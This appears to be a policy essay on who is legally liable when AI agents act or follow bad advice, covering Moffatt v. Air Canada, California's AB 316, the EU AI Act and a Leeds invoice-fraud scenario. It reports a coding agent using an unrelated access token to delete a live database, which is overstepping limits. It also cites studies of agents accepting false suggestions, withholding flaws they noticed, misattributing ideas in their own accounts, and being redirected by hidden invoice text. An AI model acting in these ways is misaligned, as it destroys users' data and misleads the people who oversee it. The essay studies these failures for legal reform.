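Courts have found it easier to assign responsibility when software gives a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

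In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also found that Moffatt, a customer, had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

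If the chatbot had passed the question to a call-centre worker and repeated a wrong reply, Air Canada would probably still have lost. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which would also have excused it for its human staff. But the claim depended on a lack of reasonable care, so a company that sent difficult questions to trained people would have a better defence than Air Canada, which gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

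If the travel business's agent told its user that they could cancel the room, the user could bring a similar claim. If the agent booked the room without mentioning cancellation, the user would have no statement to rely on, and *Moffatt* would help much less. *Moffatt* is also a small claims decision, so other courts do not have to follow it.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. Like the Canadian tribunal, the court refused to put the burden of checking on the public. The Kansas Supreme Court, by contrast, excused a neurologist who gave informal advice, partly because the doctor receiving it could judge it for himself. An AI agent that takes advice is somewhere between the consumer and the doctor. The company that designed the agent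 chose how much checking it would do, so the company has less excuse than Moffatt for accepting a wrong answer.

The same questions arise when an agent acts. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. The incident involved a user, a business offering the agent and a model developer, but the agent had not asked anyone for advice. If a support worker had told it that the volume was safe to delete, that worker would have been a fourth candidate for blame.

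Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) likewise concludes that agents with digital wallets cannot be legally responsible under existing US law.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.law, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts links the rule to a 1979 IBM maxim that computers cannot be accountable.

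The law removes one defense but doesn't make anyone liable, so the person suing still needs an ordinary claim, such as negligence. In the hotel example, the user could sue the travel business and the model developer, and neither could argue in its defense that the agent had made its own decision. Florida takes almost the opposite approach, and its traffic code treats an engaged driving system as the vehicle's operator.

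The support worker probably falls outside AB 316, having neither developed nor modified the agent. It is more accurate to say that the agent's owner used the worker than that the worker "used" the agent, though someone could argue the latter. The worker's natural defence is that the agent relied too heavily on one answer. This is an argument about causation, and AB 316 still allows evidence on causation and foreseeability, so the law would matter little to the worker even if it applied.

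AB 316 also lets defendants show that other people or companies were at fault, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. So although a company cannot blame its software, it can still blame a person who advised the software. As with driverless cars, blaming that person will probably help the company only if they work for an outside contractor.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

Before anyone argues about blame, the user will want to know whether the hotel booking is binding. In the US, the Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action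 is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Both laws define an electronic agent as a program that acts without review or action by an individual. The support worker only interpreted a cancellation clause, so the agent probably still counts as having acted without review. If the worker had approved the purchase, the agent might not have met the definition, and ordinary contract law would decide whether the user was bound.

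If the user had asked for a room that could be cancelled, their best argument would be that the agent exceeded its instructions, so the booking should not be attributed to them. The hotel would reply that it received a valid card and a clear order, and knew nothing about the question or the answer. Neither statute settles that dispute, because both leave attribution largely to other law.

The 1999 act also lets an individual undo their own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 might benefit. The rule would not help the user here, because the user made no error and the mistake happened on the user's own side of the transaction. The support worker is not a party to the contract, and neither law imposes a duty on someone in that position.

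### The EU's deployers and overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates the people involved with an AI system more directly. It defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The holidaymaker is therefore not a deployer, but a business that runs an agent for its customers can be.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions that come with the system and to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which copies the text as consolidated in July 2026, has the same wording.

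These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices.

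Booking a hotel is not a high-risk use, so Article 26 would not cover the support worker even in 2028. The article would cover an agent that screens job applicants. Suppose such an agent asks a remote worker whether a foreign diploma meets a job's requirements, and the worker wrongly answers "No". The article would require the employer to have assigned competent people to oversee the agent, but it would place no duty on the worker.

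It is unclear whether the worker would need any training. An employer could assign oversight to a well-trained manager who reviews the agent's shortlists, then let an untrained contractor answer the agent's questions about diplomas. The contractor would be supplying information to the system, not overseeing it. The applicant's best argument would be that the manager cannot oversee the system competently without knowing who answers its questions. If the system's instructions specify who may answer, the employer would also have to follow them. California's rules for driverless cars are more precise, because they require a company to certify each remote assistant for each type of request.

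The "authority" requirement would be valuable if it covered advisers, because a person with authority over the system could stop it, whatever it had asked.

Enforcement of the AI Act's transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. Deployers must label deepfakes, and they must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest unless a human had editorial control over it. If an agent asked someone to confirm a date and then published such text, the deployer would still have to label it, because confirming one fact is not editorial control.

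### Europe's new product rules

The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. The new version covers software sold on its own and, as the law firm Freshfields explains, lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the user who lost 900 on a hotel room.

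The directive would matter if an agent's mistake injured someone, damaged property or destroyed private data. A company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the harm. If a household robot had a defect and also received bad remote advice, the manufacturer would have to pay the victim in full and make any claim against the adviser separately. This is much better for victims than California's law, which lets the defendant blame the adviser in the victim's own lawsuit.

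The new directive may also apply to the business that employs the adviser. It treats a digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, as part of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. A company that sells answers to other companies' agents could be supplying something similar. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a human's typed reply as a digital service. Even if it did, the directive would make companies liable, not the employee who typed the reply.

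### Singapore's guidance for businesses

Singapore has a framework written specifically for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement of 22 January, calls it the first in the world. The framework gives organisations guidelines, so a business does not break the law simply by ignoring it.

Singapore's framework has four steps, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. An organisation should assess the risks and limit what its agents can do, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help end users act responsibly through transparency and training. The fourth step gives end users such as the holidaymaker a role, which the other instruments do not.

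A business could follow the second step by having a person approve every payment above a certain amount. That might have saved the 900 if the person had read the cancellation terms again. But the support worker's answer came before any such approval and looked like routine information. The approver would probably have seen a note that the room could be cancelled and had no reason to doubt it. The business would also have to treat the question to the support worker as a critical point, which the framework's four steps do not clearly require.

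### The gaps the Law Commission found

English law has no equivalent of AB 316, but it starts from the same premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has stated that AI has no legal personality in English law, so an AI system cannot itself be responsible for harm. People and businesses can be, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Law Commission worries about "liability gaps", where nobody is legally responsible for what an AI system did.

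Its first example is a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers tested it thoroughly, it had never harmed anyone before, and nobody can discover why it did so. The Commission doubts that the makers could successfully argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable in law, and a robot that moves around a home obviously might hurt a child. But they could still avoid liability in negligence by showing that they took all reasonable care.

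In the second example, which concerns crime, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns to make false statements because they bring in more money. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is an offence, but no employee read them. If the company neither knew about them nor consciously took an unreasonable risk, nobody has committed the offence. Britain's self-driving rules avoid this problem by ignoring the imaginary driver's state of mind, but they apply only to vehicles.

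A remote adviser could change the second example. If the system had asked an employee whether a claim was true, and the employee had knowingly confirmed a lie, at least one human would have had a guilty mind and might be prosecuted. The company would not necessarily be prosecuted, because English law generally attributes a person's knowledge to a company only in limited circumstances, and a junior employee's knowledge rarely counts.

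The Commission also finds it unclear what the law expects of people who work with AI. It asks when a doctor may reasonably reject an AI system's diagnosis, particularly if the system is better than doctors at reading that kind of scan. It warns that people who monitor a reliable system tend to stop checking it. Both concerns are about people relying on machines, whereas the support worker gives advice that a machine relies on. The paper's closest example to the worker's situation is customer service chatbots, which have little human oversight except when they refer an enquiry to a person.

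The paper makes no proposals for reform. It leaves open whether courts, regulators or Parliament should define these duties, and it notes that it may be right for no one to be held responsible for some harms. The Commission is, however, working on a product liability project that will consider AI.

Until Parliament or the courts go further, the support worker's liability depends on ordinary negligence law. English courts are reluctant to make people pay for purely financial losses caused by careless statements unless the speaker took responsibility for the advice, and they rarely find that an employee did so personally. The worker who misread the hotel's terms would therefore probably owe the user nothing, though the travel business might. Someone who wrongly told a household robot that the floor was clear would be more likely to be liable, because the harm would be physical and easy to foresee.

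## Which of these rules could work for AI agents

A contractor who gives an AI agent bad advice will often not be liable under ordinary negligence law, and it may be unclear who is. The law on driverless vehicles and remote doctors suggests six rules that could settle the question, and all six can be tested on one example.

A building firm in Leeds uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A company in California sells the agent and pays contractors in Manila to answer the agent's questions. An invoice for £9,000 arrives, apparently from the firm's usual timber merchant but with a new account number. The agent stops and sends a contractor the message "Please check this invoice." The contractor sees the invoice and a matching order, but not the merchant's old account number, and types "Approved". The agent pays, and the money goes to a fraudster.

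British payment rules leave it unclear who bears this loss. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the London security think tank RUSI, considers a similar case in which hidden text in an invoice tricks an agent into using new bank details. A bank must refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, but customers can authorise payments in advance, so the bank could argue that the firm did so when it set up the agent. Since October 2024, consumers, charities and very small businesses have also been able to get their money back if a fraudster tricks them into sending it. Those rules require the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and RUSI finds it unclear how they apply when the target is software. It is no clearer how they apply to the Leeds case, where the fraudster deceived a contractor whom the customer had never met.

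### One organisation answers before the agent may act

Under Britain's 2024 Act, every authorised vehicle must have a self-driving entity, and the US uniform act bars a car from the road until a company has agreed to be its driver. An equivalent rule for AI agents would bar them from spending money, sending messages or deleting files for a customer until a named organisation had accepted responsibility for the results.

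Designers, deployers and users all contribute to what an agent does. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended on blame, companies might try to escape it by pointing to the agent's autonomy. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, so that a firm cannot use its agent's reasoning as a defense.

The building firm uses the agent under its own authority, so it is a deployer in the EU's sense, but it is also the victim. If the law held the deployer responsible, the firm would be answerable to itself. Holding the California company responsible would be better because it chose the contractors, worded the question and decided that one word could release £9,000. The company would repay the firm and then try to recover the money from the contractors' employer.

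A named organisation is of little use if it has no money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the law may eventually have to require people to run capable agents through a special type of company, an "A-corp", whose owners would normally risk only what they had invested. An A-corp with only £200 could not repay the Leeds firm. The paper replies that existing legal doctrines can sometimes make a company's owners liable, and it is open to making owners pay more. Compulsory insurance would be simpler, and British motor law already relies on it.

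Enforcement is the harder problem. A car needs number plates and uses public roads, where police can see it. Anyone can download an agent and run it at home, so a register of responsible organisations would be easy to ignore. However, an agent that pays invoices needs a bank account, and one that sends emails needs an email provider. Banks could refuse payments from agents that have no named organisation behind them, much as a state refuses to register a car without a provider. This rule would miss agents that work only on their owner's computer, but those are less likely to harm strangers.

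### A person who commands an action has heavier duties than one who advises

British law and California's rules both put heavier duties on a person who drives a car from an office than on one who only advises it. Courts can apply this distinction to cars because steering and braking are physical acts, and it is usually clear who performed them.

People guide an agent mostly by typing, not with a steering wheel, and the same sentence can be advice or a command. In Manila, "Approved" could have meant that the invoice matched the order, which is advice, or that the agent should pay it, which is a command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what agents ask people for, including missing information, approval of an irreversible action, login credentials, physical work and acceptance of responsibility for a judgment. These requests might all arrive in the same chat window.

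A court could treat the person as having advised the agent if it weighs their reply against other evidence, and as having commanded the action if the reply triggers it automatically. Under that test the contractor commanded the payment, but it would be unfair to impose heavier duties on someone who did not know that one word would send the money. The test should therefore also require that the person knew what the reply would do.

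Companies can design the question to make clear whether the person answering is advising or deciding. Waymo says its cars' questions to staff are often multiple choice, according to The Autopian, a car website. An agent could show one button labelled "The invoice matches the order" and another labelled "Send £9,000 to an account this supplier has not used before". Someone who pressed the second button could not claim to have only given advice.

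Koopman, the safety researcher, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the industry wants to put off the question of accountability for as long as it can. Companies that sell agents could do the same by labelling every human reply as advice, so that nobody has the heavier duties. This is a strong objection to separating advice from commands if the label decides whether the company pays. It is much weaker if a named organisation is responsible either way and the label affects only the individual's duties, because the company then gains nothing by calling a command advice.

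### Blaming the nearest person

A company might be tempted to treat a low-paid contractor as the person in command. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a system's failure can fall on a nearby human who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it.

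One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators in the control room turned off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The contractor in Manila was in a similar position, because the screen did not show the one number that would have exposed the fraud.

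Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. The NTSB then reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been disabled. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so she was not blameless, but she had not designed the software or chosen to disable the braking.

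In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technician. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the fault, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that a remote adviser is most at risk of blame after an early, highly publicised accident. The headline blaming human error for the Austin school bus violation fits this pattern.

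Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame in a few well-known cases, so the article does not show how often courts make the same mistake. Later work on AI raises the same concern. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug, and people then blame the nurse whose job was to check it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for poorly designed systems. It would let an agent prepare the checks on an invoice but keep the finance department responsible for the payment.

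On the other hand, protecting advisers could make them careless. If the California company always pays, a contractor who earns a fixed sum per answer has little reason to do more than click "Approved" and move on. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the people who answer for a decision need both real discretion and some fear of punishment. A person in a moral crumple zone has only the fear, and a fully protected contractor who could refuse a payment would have only the discretion.

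Fear of loss is not enough to make people careful, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, a user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Many of these users stopped checking even though their own files were presumably at stake. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how many losses careful users prevented. But they suggest that the number of prompts affects how carefully people check at least as much as who bears the loss from a mistake.

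A sensible compromise would make the organisation pay for contractors' honest mistakes and let it remove those who do not do the work. A contractor who approved invoices without opening them could lose the job, and one who helped the fraudster could face prosecution. The contractor in the Leeds case opened the invoice and checked it against the order, so neither penalty should apply.

### Advisers must be qualified in proportion to the harm

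Medical boards license the doctor, and California requires a company to certify each remote assistant for each type of request. France combines the two approaches. According to DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate, a remote operator must hold the driving licence for the vehicle's category, and a separate supervisor checks that operators follow the procedures.

The qualification a person needs to advise an agent should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Anyone could tell an agent when a shop closes, but only someone trained to spot payment fraud should be able to release £9,000 to a new account. That training would teach the contractor to treat changed bank details as a warning sign and to phone the merchant on a number the firm already had.

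Critics will say agents make too many decisions for qualified people to review. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that human review becomes impractical when agents make hundreds of decisions across a network. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured a median agent payment of $0.007 and calculated that one human review costs 143 times as much as that payment. Their employer develops automated fraud detection, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound.

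A shortage of qualified people also causes delays. In a filing with the CPUC, California's public utilities commission, Waymo described the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Its cars asked remote staff to confirm that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights. From about 5 p.m. there were far more requests than usual, replies took longer, and the cars waited.

The rule answers the cost objection because it requires qualifications in proportion to the harm. A review that costs about a dollar makes no sense for a payment of less than a cent, but it is cheap for an invoice of £9,000. Small payments need a cap on total spending instead, because small errors can add up. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested 12 model configurations with simulated sellers, some of which requested a second payment for data the agent had already bought. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 of these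 cases. A spending cap would limit such losses without an adviser.

It is less certain that qualified people would catch the errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40 percent of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46 percent. Participants who set standing rules in advance let through about 60 percent, mostly because they chose "ask me" for nearly every category and then approved the actions when asked.

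Yan's participants were untrained and had nothing real to lose, so trained contractors might do better. A certification test could measure this by adding fake invoices to a contractor's queue and counting how many they catch. Companies would have to repeat the test, because people tire of approving things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two developers, Anthropic and Perplexity, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of checking each action.

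The comparison with doctors and remote vehicle staff fails because an AI agent's advisers may be unknown. Waymo knows who works for it, but an agent could post its question on an online marketplace and get an answer from a stranger. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a site where agents can hire people. The site labelled 300 of 303 job offers as coming from a human, including every offer posted through an automated interface, so workers could not tell who or what they were working for. An agent could also ask twenty strangers and follow the majority, and then there would be nobody whose licence a regulator could usefully withdraw.

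The adviser may also be another AI. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents that had a second agent read long documents for them. The second agent's reports sometimes contained false claims, and the first agent adopted the false claim up to 94.7 percent of the time. If a second AI had replaced the contractor in Manila, the payment would probably still have gone through.

The law could set up certification for services that supply answers to AI agents, whether people or software produce the answers. Both kinds of service would have to pass the same tests for each type of question. An agent could send high-stakes questions only to a certified service, but could still use an anonymous marketplace for low-stakes ones, such as questions about opening hours.

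### The law of the place where the effect falls applies

US medical boards apply the law of the patient's state, wherever the doctor is. Under the same rule, British law would apply to the invoice, because the loss fell on a firm in Leeds. The firm could complain to a British regulator without having to learn Californian or Philippine law.

But a car is on one street at a time, while an agent's task may have no fixed territory. The same agent could email the firm's customers in thirty countries or delete a German client's file from an Irish server. If each country's rules applied, the California company could not know in advance which ones it had to follow, and a contractor might need to qualify in thirty countries to approve one email.

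Using separate rules for permission and compensation would solve much of this. The customer's country, which the company knows from the start, could decide whether the company may offer the agent and what qualifications its advisers need. Compensation could depend on where the injured person is, as it often does when a product sold abroad hurts someone. Countries could also recognise one another's checks on contractors, as in the medical licensing compact. The company would still face unfamiliar law if its agent harmed a stranger abroad, as exporters do.

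British regulators would have little power over the contractor in Manila even if British law applied, which is partly why the Law Commission wanted to ban driving from abroad. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote vehicle staff work, how qualified they are and how long messages may take to reach them. Location matters less for most agents, because tasks such as handling an invoice can wait an hour, unlike driving in traffic. British authorities' ability to reach the organisation responsible for the agent matters more, so they could require a company from abroad to appoint a representative in Britain or hold insurance there.

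### The agent must be able to reject unsafe advice

All seven companies that answered Senator Markey said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Britain's 2024 Act would generally make the self-driving entity responsible if a vehicle followed it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents. It treats whoever receives information and acts on it as responsible for accepting it, so an agent should reject a deceptive result from a tool. But an agent cannot pay compensation, so its maker would have to be held responsible.

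Current agents are not good at rejecting advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, added a plausible but wrong user suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, another AI model that had seen the correct solution wrote the suggestions. The suggestions were confident opinions, such as "I think the issue is in...", rather than orders. The original tasks and grading stayed the same, so an agent that ignored the suggestion could score as well as before.

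The researchers tested five models on the six benchmarks, and scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest relative fall, 46.7 percent, from 67.4 to 36.0 on a set of command-line tasks. The benchmark closest to the invoice example simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Human experts wrote the false beliefs for that benchmark, for example that upgrading to business class would solve the customer's problem.

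| Model | Customer service score | Score with a wrong suggestion | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 79.2 | −11.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 89.1 | 68.8 | −22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 | 65.8 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 67.2 | −26.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 | 53.8 | −37.2% |

These falls happened even though the simulated customer had instructions to back down if the agent disagreed. In their private reasoning, the three Gemini models identified the flaw in an average of 92.1 percent of conversations, but in 23 to 34 percent of those conversations they did not tell the customer. When an agent did follow bad advice, the most common reason was that it accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it.

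A general instruction to watch for misleading suggestions cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss on customer service from 26.5 to 7.3 percent, but only from 10.5 to 9.3 percent on a benchmark of software bugs. Newer models may resist such suggestions better, but greater ability may not be enough, because models in the study tended to lose more on the benchmarks where they normally did well.

The study measures how much damage bad advice does, not how often people give it. Its suggestions also came from the user at the start of the task, whereas the contractor in Manila was answering a question from the agent. An agent may trust an answer it asked for even more.

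In another of the study's experiments, the researchers instructed agents fixing software bugs to follow the wrong suggestion every time. The agents still recovered and solved 50 to 61 percent of the tasks, because they could run tests and see that the suggested fix did not work. The car in Austin probably had no such test for a misread bus. The Leeds agent had only a partial test, since it could see that the account number had changed but not whether the merchant had switched banks.

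The rule should therefore require more than the ability to say no. An agent that stops for a particular reason should not continue until the reply deals with that reason. The reply "Approved" did not address the new account number, so the agent should have held the payment and asked again, or asked someone else. In this respect, the rule suits many agents better than it suits cars, because holding an invoice for a day does little harm, whereas a car that waits may block the road.

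Training agents to overrule people carries a serious risk. Human guidance is one of the main ways to keep an agent under control, and an agent that rejects advice it considers unsafe might also reject a correction. The agent should therefore be allowed to refuse advice to go ahead, but required to obey any instruction to stop. If it wrongly refuses to make a payment, the payment may be late, which the firm can usually put right, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

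Makers might also respond to this liability by designing agents that never ask for advice, but they would gain little if a named organisation were already liable for the agent's unaided mistakes. Together, the two kinds of liability would give the California company a reason to ask for advice whenever a good answer would reduce its losses, and to check the answer.

### The record of the question, the screen and the reply

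According to the Library of Congress (2021), German law requires the registered keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store the number and times of authorised alternative manoeuvres, and techUK wants similar logs in Britain. The same rule would be easier to apply to AI agents, because their questions and the adviser's answers are already digital. The record would have to contain the question, everything the adviser could see, the reply and what the agent did next.

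It would also have to connect records held by several companies. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. In the Leeds case, the bank would have a payment, the California company would have the word "Approved", and the contractors' employer would have a completed task.

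The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop technical standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. Fortune describes one way to build such a chain. The agent's provider digitally signs a record of the user, the agent and the limits of the task, which the retailer and payment service can check before they act.

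An agent's own account of what happened is a poor substitute for system records. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that agents' explanations come after the event and that regulators should rely only on records that the surrounding systems capture at the time. Wu and colleagues provide some support. They found that agents sometimes adopted a user's wrong suggestion and described it as their own idea, so an agent's explanation might not mention the adviser.

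Many companies will object that such records are expensive and intrusive. The records would contain customers' invoices and could let an employer monitor every answer a contractor gives. The company holding them would also have a reason to get rid of embarrassing ones. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by requiring companies to delete records after the time limit for legal claims, store them in a form that reveals later changes, and give contractors access to the records of their own answers.

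Contractors have the most to gain from a complete record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects. A log that contained only the command and the user's "yes" would make the user look careless. If the Leeds record contained only the word "Approved", the contractor would look responsible for losing £9,000. A record that included the screen would show that the old account number was missing and that the question never mentioned a change of bank.
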